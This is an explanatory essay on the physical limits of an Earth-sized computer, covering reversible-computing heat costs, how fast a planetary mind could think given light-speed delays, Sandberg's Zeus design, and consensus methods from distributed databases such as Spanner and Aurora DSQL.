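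When two processors have to meet, the chance that each is at the meeting point is proportional to the bias b, so the chance that both are there is proportional to b². With a bias of 1 per cent, each is there about 2 per cent of the time, and both are there together about 0.04 per cent of the time. The two therefore advance at a rate proportional to b², whereas a lone processor advances at a rate proportional to b.

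A processor that arrives early for a meeting cannot just stop and wait, because waiting is irreversible. If time ran backwards, nothing in the stationary processor's state would determine when it should set off. To stay put, it has to keep erasing information about how long it has been there, which releases heat. Earley also tried letting the early processor count while it waits and then count back down to zero after the meeting, which is reversible but no faster. A meeting of three processors is slower still, at b³, unless the designer breaks it up into meetings of two.

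Faster or more orderly machines also incur this penalty. Processors could avoid it if they moved smoothly through their programs and met at exactly predictable times. But the noise that disrupts the billiard-ball computer also makes arrival times unpredictable, so a processor has to discard at least one bit to wait.

The bias b falls as the machine grows, because the surface supplies less energy to each processor. It is 25,000 times smaller in a machine the size of the Earth than in a 1-centimetre one, so lone processors advance 25,000 times more slowly, and meetings happen 640 million times more slowly.

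The first part of *Engines of Parsimony* considers a ball 1 metre in radius, filled with processors 10 nanometres across that each take one step per second, forward or backward. If the surface can shed 500 watts per square metre, the bias can reach about 0.4. A lone processor then gains a net step every two or three seconds, and a meeting takes about six seconds. In an Earth-sized ball of the same material, the bias would be about 1.6 × 10^-4. A lone processor would gain a net step in a little under two hours, and a meeting would take more than a year.

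Making the processors jitter faster would speed up the work each one does alone but would not make meetings more frequent, because at a fixed heat budget b² is inversely proportional to the jitter rate. Each meeting in effect releases about as much heat as erasing a bit or so. The planet can shed heat only through its surface, so it is limited to about 3 × 10^37 meetings per second at 300 kelvin, and this limit grows only as R². A reversible planet therefore has no advantage over an irreversible one if every step of a computation is a meeting.

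Sharing memory has the same problem. Small processors need to borrow memory from a common pool and return it, and the third part of *Engines of Parsimony* finds that every simple way of doing this fails when the bias is weak. For example, if the units of memory float freely, the processors can use only a fraction of the pool roughly equal to b. Earley solves this by having a processor save up enough energy for each exchange, which takes about as long as a meeting.

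### Fewer meetings, or one worker

*Engines of Parsimony* proposes two remedies, one of which is to ration meetings. The designer reserves part of the energy supply for meetings and lets only a small fraction of processors meet at any time. If that fraction is about equal to b, meetings go as fast as lone steps. In the Earth-sized example, roughly one processor in 6,000 could be in a meeting at any moment. Rationing lets a few processors meet within hours while the rest compute alone, but it does not raise the planet's total number of meetings.

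The amount of private work needed depends on the hardware. The planet of sliding rods could perform about ten billion private operations for every meeting its surface allows. It might suit a search through separate possibilities well, but it would not suit a mind organised like a human brain, because neurons spend most of their time responding to one another.

The other remedy is to run only one part of the computer, so that no part has to wait for another. It relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which a quantum system that is checked often enough hardly drifts, because the chance of an error grows as the square of the time between checks. With frequent checks, a quantum computer could run a few parts at full speed instead of many parts very slowly, for the same total throughput. In the extreme case, only one part is active, and it switches between tasks as an ordinary processor does when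 it runs several programs.

This looks much harder to apply to a planet, because a single worker would have to wait for data to arrive from thousands of kilometres away. The scheme also fails if the machine is too warm or the checks are too slow, and Earley concedes that checking a large system as a whole is impractical. Rationing is more plausible, though it would leave most of the planet out of contact with the rest most of the time.

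## How fast a planetary mind could think

Together, the switches in the reversible planet of sliding rods perform 3 × 10^47 operations per second, but each one moves only three times a second. Whether such a planet thinks quickly depends on which of at least four meanings of "speed of thought" is used. An Earth-sized computer could be far ahead of a human on three of them, but would be roughly level on the fourth, which depends on how long signals take to cross the planet.

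### Four kinds of speed

Switching speed is how often a single part can change state, like how fast one clerk in a large company types. The speed-up factor is how many seconds of thought a mind has for each second a human has, so an employee who did a week's thinking in a day would have a speed-up factor of seven. Throughput is the total work done in a given time, like all the paperwork the company gets through in a day.

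The remaining kind of speed has no standard name, but it can be called "global response time". It is the time a signal from one part takes to reach every other part, plus the time their responses take to come back. In the company, it is how long head office waits for an answer from its most distant branch. The wait grows with the distance to that branch, and faster clerks do little to shorten it.

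| | Human | Earth-sized computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | Up to about 100 firings per second for a neuron | 10^9 per second for sliding rods, at most about 10^15 for molecular parts |
| Speed-up factor | 1 | Perhaps a million, for small minds inside it |
| Throughput | One brain | About 10^16 brains, with the surface at 300 kelvin |
| Global response time | Roughly a tenth to a quarter of a second | At least 0.085 seconds |

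The throughput figure is for a planet whose processors are only as energy-efficient as brains. Because of heat, only about one in 10^17 of the sliding rods could run at the full speed in the table at any moment.

### Crossing the Earth

Light takes 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter, 85 to cross it and return, and 67 to travel half way round the surface. Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average distance between two random points in a ball as 36/35 of its radius. For the Earth, that is about 6,550 kilometres, which light covers in 22 milliseconds.

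Real signals would probably be slower. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal through a fibre crossing the centre of the Earth would take 64 milliseconds one way and 127 for the round trip. Hollow light guides would avoid most of this slowdown, if builders could keep them open against the pressure.

More links would raise the planet's bandwidth but would not shorten these delays, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

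### Delay measured in steps

Whether 42 milliseconds is a long time depends on how much a part could do while it waits. Sandberg measures this with the delay ratio:

S = L/(vt)

L is the length of the system, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time one local processing step takes. For a brain, he uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives a ratio of 1. A neuron can therefore complete about one step while a signal crosses the brain. His later essay gives a ratio between 0.1 and 10, because delays in the brain range from a few milliseconds to about 100 milliseconds.

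The essay gives a ratio of about 0.3 for a chip that takes a billion steps per second and sends signals at a tenth of the speed of light. At four billion steps per second, the same chip would have a ratio slightly above 1, close to a brain's.

Sandberg's review also gives the Internet a ratio of about 3, only slightly higher than the brain's. That figure holds only if a step takes about a millisecond, as it does in a neuron. For processors that take a billion steps per second, the same network has a ratio of about three million.

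The Earth's ratio depends almost entirely on how fast its parts run:

| System | Time per step | Time for a signal to cross | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Chip | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Earth of sliding rods, slowed to suit its heat budget | 0.3 seconds | 42 milliseconds | 0.1 |
| Earth of sliding rods at full speed | 1 nanosecond | 42 milliseconds | 4 × 10^7 |
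| Earth of the fastest molecular switches | 10^-15 seconds | 42 milliseconds | 4 × 10^13 |

By this measure, the slowed reversible planet is more tightly knit than a brain, but only because its parts are so slow.

A planet is as tightly knit as a brain when its delay ratio is 1. For a ball of radius R with signals at the speed of light c, that means a step of

t = 2R/c

Sandberg's essay uses a radius of 6,000 kilometres and gets 0.04 seconds per step, or 25 steps per second. The Earth's actual radius gives between 23 and 24 steps per second. If each step must wait for a reply from the far side, the time doubles and the rate falls to about 12 steps per second.

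The same formula gives the radius of the largest tightly knit region for a given step. With steps of a nanosecond, it is 15 centimetres. The Earth has about 8 × 10^22 times the volume of such a region, so a planet of parts running at that speed could contain many tightly knit regions but could not be tightly knit as a whole.

A planet that worked like an enlarged brain would think more slowly than a human. Its parts would take about 25 steps per second, whereas neurons can fire up to 100 times per second, so it would run at about a quarter of human speed. If a step in the human brain is instead taken to last one millisecond, as in Sandberg's review, the planet would run at about a fortieth of human speed.

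### How quickly people think

The economist Robin Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) about a future economy run by emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. According to its chapter *Scales*, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark reports the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate that a person takes about a quarter of a second to consciously recognise a complex object after light from it enters the eye. The blink reflex is faster because it uses a small circuit that bypasses most of the brain, and it can close the eyelid within a tenth of a second. Tegmark estimates that a person has at most about ten conscious thoughts or perceptions per second.

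People also take longer to react to unexpected things. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to sequences of stimuli, some more predictable than others. Each extra bit of surprise added 32 milliseconds to their reaction time. That corresponds to about 31 bits per second, not counting the time people need to react even to a fully expected stimulus.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated how much information people's actions carry. They included only differences that matter to the task, so which key a typist presses counts, but how hard doesn't. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

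People process information slowly even when they are only memorising it, so slow fingers are not the main reason. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of 2^65 arrangements, which is about 12 bits per second. A memory champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second. The tasks that Zheng and Meister reviewed range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

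A person's behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion, 100 million times as much. Zheng and Meister think this ratio may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, also transmits about 10 bits per second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the figure for conscious tasks, but objected in The New York Times (2024) that it would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies to do fixed tasks. However, it suggests that even a brain implant with a huge number of channels might transmit language no faster than a phone call, because the person would still have to decide what to say.

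### Ten thoughts a second

Tegmark argues that if consciousness requires the parts of a system to communicate, larger systems must have slower thoughts. He expects an Earth-sized artificial intelligence to have "only about ten conscious experiences per second, like a human". A brain-sized one could have millions of times more than a human, and a galaxy-sized one would have one global thought every 100,000 years or so.

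His figure for the Earth is about right on his own assumptions. He allows a galaxy like ours one thought every 100,000 years, which is roughly how long light takes to cross it. The same rule gives the Earth about 24 thoughts per second, or 12 if each needs a reply from the far side. But he is wrong that the galaxy could have had no more than about a hundred experiences in the history of the universe. At his rate, it could have had about 138,000.

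The assumption of one thought per crossing is doubtful. By Sandberg's figures, a signal can cross a brain in about a millisecond, so Koch's quarter of a second leaves time for as many as 250 crossings. If recognising an object takes many exchanges between distant parts of the brain, a planet that worked the same way would need just as many, at 42 milliseconds each:

| Crossings needed for one global thought | Time on an Earth-sized computer | Thoughts per second |
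|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 milliseconds | 24 |
| 2 | 85 milliseconds | 12 |
| 10 | 0.42 seconds | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.2 seconds | 0.24 |

A planetary mind would therefore match a human's pace only if each global thought needed signals to cross the planet just a few times. Its designers could reduce the number of crossings by having each region finish as much work as possible before sending anything to the others.

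Thoughts can also overlap. People can have up to about ten perceptions a second, even though each takes a quarter of a second to reach consciousness, so two or three must be in progress at once. Similarly, a planet could start a new global exchange every microsecond without waiting for earlier ones to finish. The delay limits how soon one global thought can build on the result of another, so a chain of such thoughts can advance by at most ten steps per second. Unrelated thoughts could be far more frequent.

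*Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) examines theories of consciousness that set a stricter condition: a mind is unified only if signals can travel both ways between its parts within a limited time. A mind spanning opposite sides of the Earth could meet this condition only if the limit were at least 85 milliseconds, the minimum time for a signal to make the round trip.

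A planetary mind's thoughts could contain much more information than a human's, even if they came no faster. A person who has ten experiences per second and acts on 10 bits per second uses about one bit per experience. A single link carrying a trillion bits per second could deliver 85 billion bits in the time a signal takes to cross the Earth and return. Nobody knows why people act on so few bits, so it is hard to say how many a planetary mind could act on.

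Sandberg worked out how large a mind could be if it ran at human speed. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds, so he concluded that a human-like mind could be at most that wide before delays began to slow it down. The Earth is less than half as wide. If a reply also has to arrive within the 100 milliseconds, the maximum is 15,000 kilometres, which is still wider than the Earth. Signals travel more slowly in glass fibre, which would lower the maximum to 10,000 kilometres, less than the Earth's width.

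Like Tegmark's estimate, the 30,000-kilometre limit assumes that signals need to cross the mind very few times to form a global thought. A mind running at human speed could be at most 300 kilometres wide if signals had to cross it in one millisecond, as they do in a brain.

### Running a mind faster

A planet's size does not slow down the smaller minds inside it. In *Scales*, Hanson estimates how fast an emulation could run by comparing nerves with electronics. Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times as fast as signals in nerves. If signal delays were the only limit, a brain-sized emulation could run at least a million times faster than a human.

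The emulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The fastest circuits that Hanson cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program can calculate one firing in 10,000 of those switching times, it does in 15 nanoseconds what a neuron does in 20 milliseconds, which is about 1.3 million times faster. The figure of 10,000 is Hanson's assumption. If each firing took a million switching times, the emulation would be only 13,000 times faster than the neuron.

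On the same assumption, sliding rods that take a billion steps per second could run an emulation at only 2,000 times human speed. On the slowed reversible planet, where each rod moves three times a second, calculating one firing would take almost an hour. A mind there would run about 170,000 times slower than a human, despite the planet's enormous throughput.

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a wide range, because a brain's neurons work in parallel. If one processor simulates a thousand neurons in turn, giving each neuron its own processor makes the mind up to a thousand times faster and takes a thousand times as much hardware. Once every neuron has its own processor, going faster requires faster processors. The heat output of reversible parts grows as the square of their speed, so doubling the speed with them would take four times the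 power.

Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still roughly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed, and thinks it is probably at least a million times human speed. But he doesn't expect most emulations to run that fast. In *Henson On Ems*, he points out that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, and emulations might not be able to afford that. In his book, the typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human.

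Extra speed is also less useful to a mind with a large body. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson argues that human reaction times suit the fraction of a second that human limbs take to swing, and that reacting faster would rarely be worth it. Smaller bodies move more quickly and so suit faster minds. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would best suit a body about a millimetre tall. By the same scaling, a body as wide as the Earth would suit a mind millions of times slower than a human's. This would not matter to a planetary mind that only computed and moved nothing.

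### Why faster minds must be smaller

Sandberg's limit of 30,000 kilometres shrinks in proportion as a mind speeds up. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human has to act as a whole within 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels 30 metres. Distances outside the mind seem correspondingly larger to it:

| Speed-up factor | Greatest width of the mind | How long light seems to take to cross the Earth |
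|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 kilometres | 0.04 seconds |
| 1,000 | 30 kilometres | 42 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 30 metres | 12 hours |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 centimetres | 16 months |

A millionfold mind that sent a question to the other side of the Earth would wait almost a subjective day for the answer.

A faster mind also produces more heat and has less surface to shed it from. If it uses energy as efficiently as a brain, a mind running k times faster than a human produces 20 × k watts. Its maximum width shrinks as 1/k and its surface area as 1/k², so the heat through each square metre grows as k³. A spherical mind in open space, cooled only by radiation, could run about 400,000 times faster than a human with its surface at 300 kelvin, or two million times faster at 1,000 kelvin. Hardware a thousand times more efficient would let it run only ten times faster.

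Coolant could carry heat away from a small mind much faster than radiation does. In the cities Hanson imagines, cooling pipes take up about half the volume. But the Earth as a whole would still have to radiate that heat, and at 300 kelvin it could radiate only enough to support about 12 billion minds running at a million times human speed.

If these minds were evenly spread over the surface, neighbours would be a little over 200 metres apart. Light would take 1.4 microseconds to go there and back, so each mind would wait about 1.4 subjective seconds for a reply, long enough to make conversation awkward. Hanson thinks meetings work well when the delay is shorter than a person's reaction time. For minds running a thousand times faster than a human, he puts the maximum distance at 15 kilometres, which gives a subjective round-trip delay of a tenth of a second. For minds running a million times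 faster than a human, the maximum would be 15 metres.

Slower minds would have many more neighbours to talk to. At a speed-up of 1,000, the same heat budget would support 12 trillion minds, each with about 17 million others within 15 kilometres. Above a speed-up of about 170,000, evenly spread minds could not converse comfortably even with their nearest neighbours. They could gather in clusters if coolant carried their heat to the rest of the surface, but messages between distant clusters would still take hours of subjective time.

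In Sandberg's review, a mind whose parts are too far apart has to slow its subjective time to keep them synchronised. He suggests that it could leave quick work to small, fast parts and guide them with slower, higher levels, much as a brain does. His later essay applies this to civilisations, arguing that one could run as slowly as it liked as a whole, and find the universe moving at a convenient speed, while the universe seemed frozen to its individual members. This is his reply to people who think that very fast civilisations would lose interest in the outside world because everything there would seem so slow.

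Keith Henson's idea of turning Jupiter into computers helped start this discussion. He later came to doubt that a large group of computers could form a mind, because delays would leave much of it unaware of what the rest was doing. In *Henson On Ems*, Robin Hanson quotes these doubts but argues that people had integrated cultures even when messages took weeks. Even for minds running a million times faster than human ones, a message across the Earth would take only half a subjective day.

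## Coordinating the parts of a planet-sized computer

To work together, the distant parts of a planet-sized computer must exchange messages and agree on a joint state. In the best-known design, the links that carry the messages fill 99.95 per cent of the planet. Reaching agreement takes several messages in a row, each with its own delay. Databases that span continents already do this in a tenth to half a second. An Earth-sized computer could be somewhat faster, but its fastest parts would complete millions of steps in that time.

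### Why not link everything to everything?

If every processor has a direct link to every other, N processors need N(N − 1)/2 links, so ten times as many processors need about a hundred times as many links. The number of processors that fit in a ball grows as the cube of its radius R, so the number of links grows as R⁶, as Sandberg points out. The links also get longer, so their total volume grows as R⁷, while the ball's volume grows only as R³.

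Sandberg assumes that each link is a light guide 0.1 micrometres wide. An Earth filled with only links of average length would hold about 1.7 × 10^28 of them, enough to connect each of 180 trillion processors to every other. At 0.3 millimetres each, those processors would fit into two Olympic swimming pools, and the rest of the planet would be wiring. This network would not work as it stands, because the links of a single tiny processor would have a combined cross-section of 1.8 square metres.

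A small-world network needs far fewer links. The neuroscientist Ed Bullmore writes in the maths magazine Plus that near neighbours in such a network are densely connected, yet the average path between any two points is short. In a network of friendships, for example, most of a person's friends know one another, but one friend abroad puts a whole foreign town within a few introductions. Researchers who compared the human brain, the nervous system of a tiny worm and high-performance computer circuits found that all three had good solutions to the same wiring problem.

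### Zeus

Sandberg's Zeus is a detailed design for a planet-sized computer with small-world wiring. It is a ball of nearly solid diamond-like material, 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the Earth's mass. The carbon would have to come from the cores of gas giants or from stars. A surrounding shield keeps out radiation and holds the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

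The basic unit is a node, a processor or memory store that works mostly on its own. Sandberg chooses its size so that light crosses it in one step, which gives a delay ratio of 1. With steps of a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), a node is 0.3 millimetres wide. Each node has about 100 links, 99 to nearby nodes and one to a distant node.

Sandberg considers putting the nodes in a central core, in clusters throughout the interior, or in a layer at the surface. He chooses the surface layer because it makes the best use of the volume and puts the nodes, which produce most of the heat, close to space. The human brain has a similar layout, with a thin cortex of cell bodies over a mass of nerve fibres.

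Two points on the surface of Zeus are on average about 12,000 kilometres apart in a straight line. A link of that length takes up as much room as 4,400 nodes. Since each long link serves two nodes, the links need about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. The nodes therefore form a layer about 1,350 metres deep over an interior full of links.

Sandberg prints a total of 5 × 10^37 nodes, which does not follow from his own volumes. Zeus has a volume of 3.1 × 10^21 cubic metres, and the nodes get one part in 2,200 of it, or 1.4 × 10^18. Each node takes 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres, so there is room for 5 × 10^28. The printed number is a billion times too high, and that many nodes would fill the Sun. Most of his later figures for Zeus inherit the mistake:

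| | Zeus as printed | Zeus corrected | The same design at the Earth's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 × 10^37 | 5 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| Links | 2.5 × 10^39 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Operations per second, with one processor per node | 10^49 | 5 × 10^40 | 2.6 × 10^40 |
| Memory, if the nodes only store data | 10^47 bits | 7 × 10^45 bits | 3.5 × 10^45 bits |
| Bits per second on each link at 4 kelvin | 7 × 10^-8 (implied) | 70 | 70 |

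The memory figure is only about 15 times too high, so it must have come from a separate calculation. Sandberg also notes that a node could hold a cluster of up to a trillion smaller processors, which would raise the number of operations accordingly.

The correction makes Zeus much weaker at calculation but much better connected. At 4 kelvin, its surface can shed only 10^10 watts, about the output of ten large power stations. Sandberg assumes that sending a bit requires at least kT of energy to circulate in the link. If all that energy became heat, each link could send only one bit every five months with the printed number of links, or 70 bits per second with the corrected number. At Sandberg's "modest" rate of a million bits per second per link, the links would use 14,000 times the power that Zeus can shed as heat, so they would have to recover nearly all of it.

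Heat slows the nodes even more. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* estimates that quantum-dot logic running at full speed produces about 62,000 watts of heat per cubic metre. Zeus can shed only 7 × 10^-9 watts per cubic metre of node. Heat output falls with the square of the speed, so the nodes would have to run about three million times slower than the table assumes. An Earth-sized version at 300 kelvin could run its nodes at about 1/430 of full speed. If the heat it can shed came from communication instead, each link could carry about 40 million bits per second.

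The links may also be too thin. The infrared light in today's long-distance fibres has a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres and does not fit in a guide 0.1 micrometres wide. Blue light might fit, but one blue photon has about 8,000 times as much energy as kT at 4 kelvin. If Zeus used all its power to send blue photons and recovered none of their energy, each long link could carry about one photon per second. Guides a micrometre wide could carry infrared light but would take up 100 times as much room, which would leave a layer of nodes only 13.5 metres deep.

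Having only one long link per node need not make messages much slower. In the Earth-sized version, each node has about 1.6 × 10^14 others within 10 metres. If the long links run between random places, at least one of those nodes probably has a long link that ends within 10 metres of any chosen destination. A message could therefore cross the planet on one long link and cover the few metres at each end through short ones, which would add about a ten-millionth of a second. The nodes would need some kind of directory to find which of the 1.6 × 10^14 long links to use.

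### No shared present

Suppose two nodes on opposite sides of the Earth change the same record ten milliseconds apart. Light needs 42 milliseconds to cross, so each node makes its change before a signal about the other's can reach it. Nodes near one of them receive the two changes in the opposite order from nodes near the other.

Time stamps help only if the clocks agree. In a ball with the Earth's mass and radius and a uniform density, gravity makes a clock at the centre lose about 30 microseconds a day compared with one at the surface. Because the Earth rotates, if engineers set each clock from its neighbour all the way round the equator, the last clock differs from the first by about 0.2 microseconds. Engineers can calculate and correct for both effects, but each clock also drifts unpredictably, so the clocks have to keep exchanging messages to stay in agreement.

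In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without using clocks. In his scheme, one event comes before another if it happens earlier on the same machine, or if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its arrival. One event also comes before another if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events, neither comes before the other, and Lamport calls them concurrent.

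Each machine keeps a counter that goes up with every event, and it attaches the current count to every message it sends. A machine that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached count. Events are ordered by count, and if two events have the same count, the one on the machine with the lower serial number comes first. All the machines can then agree on one order that never puts an effect before its cause.

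But Lamport's order is arbitrary for concurrent events, and most events on a planet-sized computer are concurrent with many others. If two processors on opposite sides of the Earth each run a billion steps per second, every step on one is concurrent with about 85 million steps on the other.

The parts also need a rule for what to do when they cannot communicate. Suppose a fault cuts the connection between two halves of the planet, and a program in one half requests a record that the other half may have changed. The system can return the local copy, which may be out of date, or leave the program without an answer until the connection is restored. Engineers call this a choice between consistency and availability, and in 2002 Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that no system can guarantee both during such a fault.

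Daniel Abadi, a database researcher, later pointed out that a similar choice remains when nothing is broken. A system can answer at once from a local copy or take time to check with other copies. This choice is routine on a planet-sized computer, because information from the far side is always at least 42 milliseconds old.

### How many messages agreement takes

Most systems that require consistency use voting. One machine, the leader, proposes a change, which takes effect when enough of the others have accepted it. If the only faults are crashes, a simple majority is enough, because any two majorities share at least one machine. Each new decision therefore involves a machine that took part in the previous one.

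A system that must survive f crashes needs 2f + 1 machines. *KCensus* (2026) uses that number to compare voting schemes on networks of up to 31 sites around the world. If faulty machines can also send false or contradictory votes, the system needs at least 3f + 1.

Voting saves time because the leader doesn't have to wait for the slowest replies. Half of a sphere's surface lies within a straight-line distance of √2 times the radius from any point on it, which is 9,000 kilometres for the Earth. A leader on the surface could therefore get replies from a majority in 60 milliseconds, compared with 85 milliseconds for the whole planet. Placing the leader at the centre would cut the time for the whole planet to 42 milliseconds.

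Agreement takes longer on real networks, whose cables run around the planet instead of through it. In *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026) tested voting among 16 sites spread over all the continents. They ran real software on a simulated network with delays taken from a year of measurements. In the standard scheme, a leader sends a proposal and the sites then exchange two rounds of votes.

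The standard scheme needs votes from 10 of the 16 sites to protect against two faulty ones, and European users waited an average of 365 milliseconds for each change. Gnan and colleagues then gave extra votes to a group of sites close to one another, so that five sites could be enough for a decision. The average wait in Europe fell to 191 milliseconds.

Giving nearby sites extra votes saved more time than removing a round of messages. Fast Byzantine Paxos skips one of the three steps but needs 13 votes instead of 10 to protect against three faulty sites. It cut the leader's time to reach a decision from 232 to 176 milliseconds, a saving of 24 per cent instead of the expected third. Keeping all three steps and giving nearby sites extra votes cut the time from 232 to 159 milliseconds.

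A planet-sized computer could likewise put most of the votes in one region, but users far from it would wait longer. In a test of reading data with a full set of votes, users in Oceania waited 243 milliseconds when European sites had the extra votes and 201 when all sites counted equally. The favoured group is also a weak point. When the leader crashed, the minimum number of sites needed for a decision rose from five to ten, and European users waited 582 milliseconds until the system redistributed the votes.

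### Databases that span continents

Google's database Spanner keeps copies of its data in several data centres and makes them behave like a single copy. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes how it handles time. Each data centre has its own GPS receivers or atomic clocks. When a program requests the time, it gets a range from the earliest to the latest possible value. The margin of error was usually between 1 and 7 milliseconds, mostly because ordinary computer clocks drift during the 30 seconds between checks against the reference clocks.

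Spanner gives each change a time stamp set to the latest time it could be at that moment, given the uncertainty of its clocks. It then waits a few milliseconds, until that time has certainly passed, before making the change visible. Any change that begins afterwards must get a later time stamp, even on another continent.

In tests with data centres less than a millisecond apart, a write took about 14 milliseconds, 5 for this wait and 9 for voting. Greater distances added much more time. Google's advertising system kept five copies of its data on the two coasts of the United States, and changes took an average of 72 milliseconds when they involved one group of records and 103 when they involved several.

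Coordination also takes longer with more participants. Separate groups of records must all agree before a joint change goes ahead, which took 17 milliseconds with one group, 43 with 50, and 151 with 200. A planet-sized computer could have 10^28 nodes, too many for one coordinator to contact.

The retailer Wayfair tested Spanner across three continents and published the results in *Quantifying Google Cloud Spanner's Geographic Latency* (2020). The leader was in Iowa, so users in Europe had to wait for a message to cross the Atlantic and return whenever they wrote data or wanted the latest version. In the worst case, the delay was 15 times that of Wayfair's existing database. Users could avoid the trip by reading a nearby copy that might be 15 seconds out of date. A planetary mind could probably do much of its work with slightly old information too.

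Amazon's Aurora DSQL delays coordination until a program has finished its work. The program reads from a local snapshot and keeps its changes private until then (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026, *Aurora DSQL*). The system then checks whether another program has changed the same records. If none has, one round of communication between regions makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, the program must start again.

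Spanner instead locks records while a program is changing them, so other programs have to wait. Brooker and colleagues mention several incidents at Amazon in which operators went to lunch while holding locks. On a planet-sized computer, even if a lock on the far side were released promptly, the message would take 42 milliseconds to arrive.

In Amazon's tests with data in Virginia and Ohio and a third site in Oregon, nearly all reads took under 2 milliseconds, local updates took about 3 milliseconds, and the final commit took about 30. The commit was faster than the 62-millisecond round trip between Virginia and Oregon because any two of the three sites were enough to complete it.

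Checking only for clashing changes can still let errors through. Suppose a hospital needs at least one doctor on call, and two are on the rota. Each sees the other's name and removes their own. They have changed different records, so the database accepts both changes, and nobody is on call. Two distant regions of a planetary mind could make the same kind of mistake, each dropping a task because the other seemed to be doing it. Amazon's customers can prevent such database errors by forcing the changes to clash, but only if they foresee the problem.

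Good clocks also let computers agree in advance on when to act. In *Tiga* (2025), a program stamps each request with a time far enough in the future for the request to reach every server involved. The servers then act in the order of the stamps, which often cuts communication to a single round trip. Spanner similarly changes the layout of an entire database by setting a future time for the new layout to take effect. A planet-sized computer could make all its parts act at the same moment this way if it sent the instruction at least 42 milliseconds in advance.

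None of this limits how many decisions can be in progress at once. Spanner starts new votes before earlier ones have finished, and votes on unrelated records do not interfere with each other. The bottleneck arises when distant regions take turns changing the same record. That record can pass from one side of the Earth to the other at most about 24 times a second, however much hardware the planet has.

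### Fast regions and slow decisions

Coordination can easily become the slowest part of a system. *Performant Synchronization in Geo-Distributed Databases* (2025) describes a five-site database in which raising the round-trip time from 10 to 200 milliseconds moved the bottleneck from computing to communication. Synchronisation also produces heat. Each time two reversible processors synchronise, they release roughly as much heat as erasing one bit. Most writers on very large computers therefore recommend layers, in which small regions work quickly on their own and larger ones coordinate them more slowly.

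For the Earth-sized version of Zeus, a hierarchy of the kind Sandberg suggests might look like this:

| Width of region | Time for light to cross | Number of such regions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 centimetres | 1 nanosecond | 3 × 10^19 |
| 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 3 × 10^10 |
| 300 kilometres | 1 millisecond | About 6,000 |
| The whole planet | 42 milliseconds | 1 |

Layers also solve the problem of consulting 10^28 nodes. If each coordinator combines the results of about 100 smaller regions, about 14 levels can cover them all. At the upper levels, a region with a hundredth of the area is a tenth as wide, so each level adds about a tenth of the delay of the level above. If the coordinators worked quickly, collecting a result from the whole planet would take only about 10 per cent longer than a single crossing.

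The coordinators would have to discard almost everything they received, because a 300-kilometre region contains about 5 × 10^24 nodes and no coordinator could pass on all their results. Such a system would work well for questions with short answers, such as which of many candidate designs is best, but poorly for questions whose answers depend on small details from everywhere at once.

The fullest recent discussion of such architectures concerns much larger machines. About 25 researchers met at MIT in June 2025 to consider "Dyson Minds", hypothetical intelligences made of swarms of computers around stars or giant black holes. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the report of that meeting, suggests that delay may matter more than power in determining whether such a swarm acts as one intelligence.

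The advice of Curtis and colleagues is to "map locally, reduce rarely". In programming, to map is to have each machine work on its own share of the data, and to reduce is to combine the results. An election works this way, since each polling station counts its own ballots and reports only the totals. The researchers also expect a large mind to need several "rates of cognition". Fast controllers would manage individual machines, a few coordinators would manage each ring of the swarm, and one slow process might synchronise the whole. The slow layers would set goals and incentives for the fast ones.

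How rarely the parts should combine their results depends on the delay. Suppose every part stops work for one round trip each time they all synchronise. To keep the waiting below a tenth of the total time, they must work separately for nine times as long as they wait:

| System | Delay one way | Separate work between meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-sized computer | 42 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds |
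| Swarm around a star like the Sun | About 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| Swarm 3.3 light-years in radius around a giant black hole | 3.3 years, centre to edge | 59 years |

A planet whose parts run at the speed of neurons could synchronise as a whole about once a second with little waste. Curtis and colleagues conclude that a Dyson Mind will probably never be tightly synchronised and should not need to be, but that is too pessimistic for such a planet. A planet of nanosecond processors is more like a Dyson swarm, because its parts take 42 million steps while a signal crosses the planet.

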